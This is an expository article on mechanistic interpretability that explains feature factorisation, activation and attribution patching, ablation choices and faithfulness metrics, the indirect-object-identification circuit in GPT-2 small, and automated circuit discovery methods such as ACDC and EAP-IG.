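# Sparse, readable circuits from neural networks: factorising and selecting features

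## Features, circuits and the two ways to make a circuit small

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to find which quantities inside the network correspond to which properties of the input, and which steps turn those quantities into behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim is enough to produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Circuits are useful only if a person can read them, but the networks are large. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons, and many of those neurons respond to several unrelated things.

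Two operations make circuits smaller and more readable. Factorising rewrites the network's activations or weights as combinations of new parts, ideally ones with clearer meanings. Selecting, or pruning, leaves the parts as they are, ranks them by their importance to a task and keeps only the top ones. Many published circuits use both, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for the effects of the other.

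### Transformers, features and superposition

The circuits in language models are circuits in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all such models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back, first through a set of attention heads and then through a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer k as a running sum:

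hₖ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, and the formula leaves out some normalisation steps. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position it can attend to, takes a weighted sum of the information it reads from those positions, and adds the result at the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs of σ are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Because each component only adds to the stream, researchers can remove or replace one contribution and see what changes downstream.

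Individual neurons are sometimes natural units for explaining a network. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, correspond to recognisable properties such as curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Most of the difficulty in explaining neurons comes from polysemantic ones, which respond to several unrelated things and so have no short label that fits. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside a network that they take to represent one recognisable property of the input.

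The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and so cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours that have to share the axes of a two-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed the effect in small trained networks. One network had only two dimensions for storing five features of unequal importance, and a ReLU on its output. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from four inputs in five), it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

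Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is fully active, the value read along a neighbouring direction is cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of zero. If features are rarely active together, these errors seldom add up, and a nonlinearity can filter out some of them. High-dimensional spaces can also hold many features with little interference, because although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

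Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when the network has enough of them to represent each feature separately.

Features describe what a network represents at one place. A circuit also describes the connections between places. It is a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information. In practice researchers apply a looser test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) counts a sparse subgraph as a circuit if it recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the target task, and accepts that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures performance. The best-studied example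 is the circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### Changing the units and choosing among them

For example, two neurons might have activations (1, 1) on input 1, (0, 1) on input 2 and (1, 2) on input 3. We can define two features as directions in activation space, A = (1, 1) and B = (0, 1). Input 1 then contains A alone, input 2 contains B alone, and input 3 contains A + B.

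| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In matrix form, this is the factorisation X = ZY, where X holds the activations with one row per input, Z holds the coefficients, and the rows of Y are A and B. There are still two units, but the new ones are easier to read. A coefficient of 1 in the column for A can only come from A, whereas an activation of 1 on neuron 2 may come from A or B, because that neuron takes part in both features.

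Selection comes afterwards. A task that needs only A keeps one unit of two. Dropping B turns the activations into (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no choice among the neurons gives that result: keeping neuron 1 alone throws away half of A, and keeping both neurons keeps B as well. It is true that neuron 1 happens to equal A's coefficient on every input, so a later layer could read A from that neuron alone. B offers no such shortcut. Its coefficient is neuron 2 minus neuron 1, so a task that needs only B takes two neurons or one feature. (The example has no more features than neurons, so neuron 2 is polysemantic without any superposition.)

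Factorising and selecting can each be done without the other. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, select without factorising. They score every connection between heads and MLPs, sort the scores and keep the top k. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) selects among raw neurons. A plain factorisation of activations yields a dictionary of features, but no circuit until someone decides which features a task needs.

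Most pipelines factorise and then select. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. Researchers who build circuits on one first replace neurons with features and then prune the features. The replacement usually increases the number of units, because the autoencoder's dictionary is typically several times wider than the vector it rewrites. The final circuit can still be small because few features are active on any one input and pruning removes most of those. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses "factorized" in a different sense, for a way of drawing a transformer in which every component connects directly to all earlier ones. This does not involve splitting any matrix of activations or weights.

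### Why a factorisation needs constraints

The example started with A and B already in hand. A method that starts from X alone has to find them, and the algebra does not single them out. For any invertible matrix R,

ZY = (ZR)(R⁻¹Y)

so ZR and R⁻¹Y reproduce the activations exactly as well as Z and Y do. If R has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), for instance, R⁻¹Y is the identity matrix and ZR is X itself, and the "features" are just the two neurons again. Statisticians know the problem from factor analysis, where, as *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) explains, any rotation of the factors gives an equally likely model and the data cannot choose between them. The same freedom exists inside networks. Elhage and colleagues describe applying a matrix M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow: the model computes exactly what it did before,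 on entirely different axes.

The fit alone cannot determine the features. *Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation* (Mu, 2026) treats the classical methods as the same product of two matrices under different structural assumptions. On the two-neuron data, those assumptions lead to visibly different features.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles, each capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible. Without the usual step of subtracting the mean, PCA on these data returns roughly (0.47, 0.88), which accounts for 95% of the total squared activation, and (0.88, −0.47). Every input needs both directions. PCA cannot return A and B, because they are 45° apart.

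Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix. Apart from the order and length of the features, which always stay free, this determines B uniquely but not A. Any feature (1, t) with t between 0 and 1 works, since (1, 1) = (1, t) + (1 − t)(0, 1); the raw neurons are the case t = 0 and A is the case t = 1. *NMF-FFB* (2025) makes the general point that non-negativity excludes arbitrary rotations but does not guarantee a unique answer. A further condition called separability can guarantee one. It requires each feature to appear on its own in at least one input, which here forces t = 1. Semi-nonnegative factorisation allows even more answers because it constrains only one of the two matrices, as *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) notes.

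Sparse coding looks for coefficients that are mostly zero. With two features, these data need at least four non-zero coefficients, and any two of the vectors (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2) reach that minimum. Two of those three pairs need a coefficient of −1, so also requiring non-negative coefficients leaves only A and B. With three features, the sparsest solution gives each input its own feature, which lists the data without explaining them. Mu reports that mathematicians have proved strong links between sparse coefficients and unique solutions, under suitable conditions. Whether a language model's activations satisfy those conditions is a separate, empirical question.

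Selection has a similar weakness, and constraining the units does not fix it. Makou and colleagues ran one discovery algorithm on a token-copying task in five models, varied the frequency of the tokens in the prompts, and repeated each run three times, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but edges specific to one frequency band also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A difference in edges between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that they implement different mechanisms.

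### Scoring a unit by patching

Selection needs a score for each unit, and the reference method is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. Then one runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites a single unit, say the output of one MLP, with the saved value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the model's score for "Paris" rises and its score for "Rome" falls, that unit carries information about the landmark. In a form close to that of Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, the effect of a unit u is

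c(u) = L(x, with u set to u(x′)) − L(x)

averaged over many pairs of an original prompt x and a changed prompt x′. L is a measure of the output, often the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A unit that supports the right answer gets a negative c(u) under this convention. Barez and colleagues subtract the other way round, and Syed and colleagues take the absolute value, so the sign of a score means little until one has checked the formula.

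What patching can find depends on the prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates units whose activations differ between the two landmarks, but it misses units that only register that the sentence is in English or that a place name should follow.

The formula above describes noising, which puts an activation from the changed prompt into the original run. A drop in performance suggests that the unit was necessary. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into the changed run, and a recovery suggests that the unit is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show why the results can disagree. In the first, the behaviour requires both of two units, so noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. In the second, either unit is enough, so denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does no harm because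 the other still works. Real transformers also have such redundancy. Backup heads take over when a researcher disables the original head, so noising understates the original head's importance.

Patching a unit changes what every later component receives from it, but one can also patch a single edge, which changes only what one chosen component receives from that unit (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024).

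All this is slow, because each unit needs its own run of the model. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small that means 144 patched runs per prompt pair, and for tens of thousands of neurons or features it soon becomes impractical. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate:

ĉ(u) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · ∂L/∂u, with the gradient taken at the original prompt x

The first factor is how far the activation would move, and the gradient is how steeply L changes with the activation. Their product is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which equals the true change in L if L is linear in u. Two forward passes give both sets of activations and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of units.

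The estimate can be poor when L changes nonlinearly. Syed and colleagues compared the two scores edge by edge on a small model that completes Python documentation strings. They found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with attribution patching overstating effects about twofold. Their circuits still matched the hand-made ones well overall, which is possible because selection uses only the ranking. The estimate fails more seriously where the gradient is zero. If L measures the distance between the patched model's output and its normal output, L is at its minimum before any patching, so every unit scores zero.

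### What to put in place of a removed unit

Patching mostly tests units one at a time. Testing a whole circuit means switching off everything outside it, but the network cannot run without a value for each removed activation. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the activation's average over some set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on a different input, which is the same as patching from a changed prompt.

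In the two-neuron example, suppose we remove B while the model processes input 3, where the activations are (1, 2). Zero ablation gives (1, 1). B's average coefficient over the three inputs is 2/3, so mean ablation gives about (1, 1.67). Resampling gives (1, 1) if the replacement comes from input 1 and (1, 2) if it comes from input 2. A later neuron that switches on when neuron 2 exceeds 1.8 would stay off under mean ablation, but resampling evenly across all three inputs would leave it on in two cases out of three. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different replacements.

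*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value and need not be neutral for a component. An average can be just as artificial, because the average B coefficient in the example is 2/3, which no input has. Values from real prompts avoid that problem but can miss parts of a circuit. If a component matters to the task but has the same value in both prompts of a pair, swapping the values changes nothing and the component looks irrelevant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation for this reason.

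The ablation also enters the usual grade for a circuit, its faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines this as

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is the average task score, and "nothing" means the model with every unit ablated. If the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 2.5 for the circuit alone and 0.5 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8. Another ablation would change both the circuit's score and the baseline, and so the grade, with the circuit itself untouched.

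Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation deletes everything a unit carries. Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen prompts, so a circuit tested on IOI prompts need not include the components that determine that a name should come next. They checked this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because a compiler had written its weights. At each position, the model reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input, so it belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three automatic discovery methods had earlier seemed to fall short on this model, but they use resampling or an approximation to it and had been judged against a reference circuit based on zero ablation. When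 each method was adapted to score edges and judged against a reference circuit based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

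## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small: the reference circuit

Researchers often test new ways of selecting units against a circuit that other people found by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. They used the model's own heads at particular token positions as units, without factorising them, then selected the heads in the circuit and worked out what each one does.

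Each prompt in the task names two people and then repeats one of the names. The repeated name is the subject ("John"), and the right answer is the other name, the indirect object ("Mary"). Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. The names appear in the order ABBA (Mary, John, John) or BABA (John, Mary, John). On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The researchers also made ABC prompts, which put three unrelated names into the same templates, keeping the grammar but leaving no right answer.

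### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one head's direct influence on a chosen receiver, excluding its influence through other heads. They run the model on an IOI prompt and its ABC counterpart and save both sets of activations. They then rerun the IOI prompt with every head frozen at its saved IOI value, except the head under test, which gets its ABC value, and record what reaches the receiver. In a last run, they insert only that recorded value at the receiver, let the rest of the model respond normally, and measure the logit difference. A large drop means the direct path from that head to the receiver matters.

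When the model's output was the receiver, three heads caused large drops and two caused large rises. The researchers then made the three heads that caused drops the receivers, looked for the heads that influence them, and continued back towards the input. The table lists the results from input to output. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, and 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
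|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals a repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Signals the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
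| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | Replaces disabled name movers |

In the example, the previous token heads record at "went" that the previous token was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads use that record to find "went". Both groups write a signal that is mostly about position. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

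At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads read this signal from the second "John" and pass it to the queries of the name movers. (An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to decide where to attend.) The signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues inverted or randomised each part separately and found that the logit difference was roughly

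2.31 · s_pos + 0.99 · s_tok

where s is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and s_tok is 0 for a random name. With both parts inverted, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The name movers then attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads guard against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later identified one of these heads, 10.7, as a copy-suppression head, the role it has in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*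 (2026).

Switching off all three name movers unexpectedly lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over. Wang and colleagues kept the eight strongest backups that did not already belong to another class, using a 2% cutoff, and they call that choice arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, may have caused the backups to form, though the researchers did not test this.

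### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, and every head inside it at positions where the circuit does not use that head. They took the means from ABC prompts with the same template and did not ablate the MLPs. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs, and F(M) the same average for the full model.

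**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56. This percentage is the plain ratio F(C)/F(M). Many later studies first subtract the score of a fully ablated model, as in the formula given earlier, so their numbers are not directly comparable with this one.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit,

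|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small. Suppose a model has two parallel mechanisms, either of which can do the task. A circuit containing just one of them is faithful. But if K is that whole mechanism, the circuit has nothing left while the model carries on with the other. There are too many subsets to check, so the researchers sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which built up K one node at a time to make the difference as large as possible, reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of its own completeness test.

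**Minimality** requires every node v in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each v there should be a set K of other nodes such that

|F(C ∖ K) − F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v}))|

is large. The set K is there because of redundancy: a backup head adds little until the name movers are gone. Every node changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was no worse than the circuit they published. It did worse on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, although both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

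The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned the subject again instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

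### Using the circuit as an answer key

The task is convenient because, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes, the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with an existing literature. The published head roles also give researchers a test they did not design themselves, which is why *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses them to check a result first obtained on other models and another task. Developers of automatic search methods such as ACDC can count how many of the known heads a method recovers. *S^3martCirc* (2026) makes such a comparison and calls the hand-found circuit the ground truth.

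High agreement with the reference circuit is useful but limited evidence that a method works. Picking 26 of the 144 heads at random would include fewer than five of the reference heads on average, so a method that finds twenty is probably detecting real structure in the model. A method that misses the main name mover heads probably has a defect.

Disagreement with the reference circuit is harder to interpret, because the reference reflects its makers' choices. They searched only among attention heads, although the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. The backup heads do little in an intact model, so a method that scores one unit at a time can reasonably omit them, but the comparison counts this as an error. A circuit can also be sufficient without some of the published parts, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports for IOI after training the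 model further so that fewer connections carry the behaviour.

Because this circuit is well known, an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a response in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of head and gives some of the heads' numbers, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

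### How the score depends on the measurement

The 87% also depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable choices. Ablating individual edges gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the ablations took the circuit's token positions into account. That version matches the original hypothesis most closely, and a score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Replacing mean ablation with resampling from ABC prompts lowered the scores, as did ignoring token positions. Scores were higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, and computing the averages over more ABC prompts raised the score.

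The percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the result was substantially higher, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The ratio becomes very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many single prompts.

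A search that resamples edges may not return the heads that Wang and colleagues validated with mean ablation. The same mismatch spoiled the comparison on the compiled transformer.

### Other wordings of the same task

The reference circuit treats ABBA and BABA prompts as one set and does not cover wordings outside its templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested it on prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times. The circuit outperformed the full model on these prompts because it lets only the second "John" send information to the duplicate token heads. It therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too, while the full model can. Adding ten edges for each extra mention of "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model's behaviour, and all the original components stayed in use.

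A circuit pooled across prompts may also understate how much word order matters. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, using singular vectors of the attention weights. In GPT-2 small, these circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and name mover 9.9 receives markedly different signals in the two groups.

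Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between wordings. For each wording, they discovered a new circuit on 600 prompts instead of using the hand-found one, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts of every wording. Their main method was EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching on edges that averages gradients along a path between the two prompts instead of using one gradient. In GPT-2 small, they also patched every edge directly. The wordings included passive prompts, which end in phrases like "John was given a drink by", and three-name prompts, in which two people give a drink to a third.

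| Model and method | Circuit found on | ABBA | BABA | Passive | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| | BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| | Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| | Three names | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 small, direct patching | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.60 | – |
| | BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | – |
| | Passive | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.02 | – |
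| Qwen2.5-7B, EAP-IG | ABBA | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| | BABA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| | Passive | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| | Three names | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, EAP-IG | ABBA | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | – |
| | BABA | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 | – |
| | Passive | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 | – |

The fair comparison is between a transferred circuit and the circuit found on the wording being tested, within the same column. Under direct patching in GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit scores 0.54 on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit scores 0.94. The BABA circuit transfers to ABBA prompts without loss, scoring 0.93. In Llama, word order and voice make little difference.

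Llama's circuit for ordinary two-name prompts scores only 0.57 on three-name prompts, whereas the circuit found on three-name prompts scores 0.98 on both kinds. Llama answers all the three-name prompts correctly, so their difficulty does not explain the drop. Difficulty might explain a drop in GPT-2 small, whose accuracy falls to 60.8% on three-name prompts.

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only when the shortfall exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. Of 21 pairs of IOI wordings across the three models, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in one and 4 in neither. Replacing names with labels such as "Person X" broke transfer in both directions in every model. They treat two-way failures as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms, since a one-way transfer can also mean that one mechanism contains the other.

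However, some of the low scores are due to the search. In GPT-2 small, the circuit that EAP-IG found on passive prompts scored 0.52 on those prompts, while the BABA circuit scored 0.85 on them, so the search evidently missed a better circuit of the same size. Plain attribution patching did even worse. Its ABBA circuit scored −0.12 on ABBA prompts, below the fully ablated model, so its transfer scores are not evidence about mechanisms.

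### Overlap or held-out tests

Comparing circuits by their parts can also mislead because the measured overlap can depend on how ties are broken and which parts are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026) show this on a task other than IOI in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short synthetic proofs in Lean, a formal proof language, and compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero. The overlap between the two models' top ten heads was 0.666, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either set. But many heads had tied scores, and the procedure broke ties by head number in both models. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, barely above a random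 baseline of 0.155.

Coarser claims held up better, but not always. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the share of the network their circuits needed. The ranking was the same whether they treated a head's query and key as one node or two, but it changed when they lowered the loss allowed after pruning from 0.08 to 0.04. A claim that one circuit is larger than another therefore needs a stated threshold too. The choice of unit also affects how sparse a circuit looks. The 26 IOI heads are 18% of GPT-2 small's heads but only 1.1% of its pairs of head and token position.

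Defenders of circuit analysis can accept all this and still deny that circuits are arbitrary. They judge a circuit by whether it predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs when everything else is ablated, rather than by whether it is the one presumed circuit. Makou and colleagues, whose copying circuits differed in their edges but worked on one another's prompts, recommend such transfer tests. To check that the tests can detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. In six models that used separate components for the two rules, the tests detected the separation. Their tests keep only the selected edges. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, as most studies do, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

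Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, apply a similar standard to the IOI circuit. They measure how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model on held-out prompts when activations outside the circuit are resampled. Any circuit that gives the same answers can score well. The hand-found circuit agreed with the model 99.00% of the time. They then replaced some of its edges and compared pairs of edited circuits of equal size. A faithfulness score based on output probabilities ranked the circuit with worse held-out agreement higher in 6.1% of pairs under resampling and 24.7% under mean ablation. Part of that difference may arise because the held-out test also uses resampling.

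Agreement of 99% is also limited evidence for a circuit, because GPT-2 small almost always picks the right name on this task. A circuit that always chose the indirect object would match nearly all of the model's choices but reproduce none of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored correct and incorrect answers separately. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors, and added 63 combinations of head and position, all of which an overlap score would have counted as false positives. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, these additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points.

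## Pruning heads, edges and neurons automatically

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment by hand, based on the previous result. Several methods now automate this process. They select which of the network's own heads, MLPs, neurons and connections to keep, without factorising them.

Most of these methods select edges, and they remove an edge by patching in its value from a changed prompt. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Researchers often judge the resulting circuit by the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more.

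### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, a greedy search that starts with the full graph G and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges, removes one temporarily, and makes the removal permanent if

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

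where H is what remains of the graph at that point. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. Each test runs on a graph that earlier tests have already thinned out, so the order of testing can change the result.

Every test requires a run of the model, so the compute needed grows with the number of edges. One search, which treated each head as a single node, took eight minutes on an A100 GPU with 50 IOI prompts from a single template. It returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the reference circuit. Searches that separated queries, keys and values and kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

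The nine heads are enough to do the task, but they do not include the negative name movers. When ACDC maximises the logit difference, keeping a head that lowers the right answer's score does not improve the objective. Even with KL divergence, which penalises changes in either direction, ACDC kept the negative heads only at very low thresholds. One such search kept 443 edges and included heads that are not in the reference circuit.

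Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC separates the reference circuit's edges from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence as the objective but only 0.589 with the logit difference. The two other methods they tested scored 0.823 and 0.789 with KL divergence, so the choice of objective mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

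### Edge attribution patching: scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues, applies the gradient estimate described earlier to edges. The score of the edge from u to v is

(u(x′) − u(x)) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

A component's input is the sum of the outputs it reads, so replacing what u sends to v changes v's input by exactly the first factor. The same gradient at v's input can therefore be used for every edge into v, and scoring all the edges takes no more passes than scoring the components.

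Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two tasks and worse on the third. In the one task where they tried it, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved on EAP alone, so they recommended running EAP first and then ACDC.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) developed EAP-IG, which deals with flat gradients by averaging gradients over m inputs between the two prompts. IG stands for integrated gradients.

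(u(x′) − u(x)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), at the embeddings z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m

Here z and z′ are the token embeddings of the original and the changed prompt. EAP-IG can score a unit using the points between them even if the unit's gradient is zero at the original prompt, so unlike EAP, it also works with KL divergence as the objective. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, which takes about five times as much compute as EAP but still far less than patching each edge.

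On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on many tasks more faithful. The main evidence for EAP had been that its circuits overlapped with the reference circuits, but both methods' circuits did so heavily, so circuits with high overlap can still differ in faithfulness.

### When either of two units is enough

ACDC and EAP both judge one edge at a time, which fails when units can stand in for each other. Suppose a model's output depends on two units through

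output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

and each unit is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one.

| x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing x or y alone changes nothing, so activation patching gives both a score of zero, even though removing them together makes the output drop sharply. Attribution patching also gives both a score of zero, because at x = y = 1 the ReLU is on its flat part and the gradient is zero. Ranking units by either score and keeping the top ones will therefore discard both x and y.

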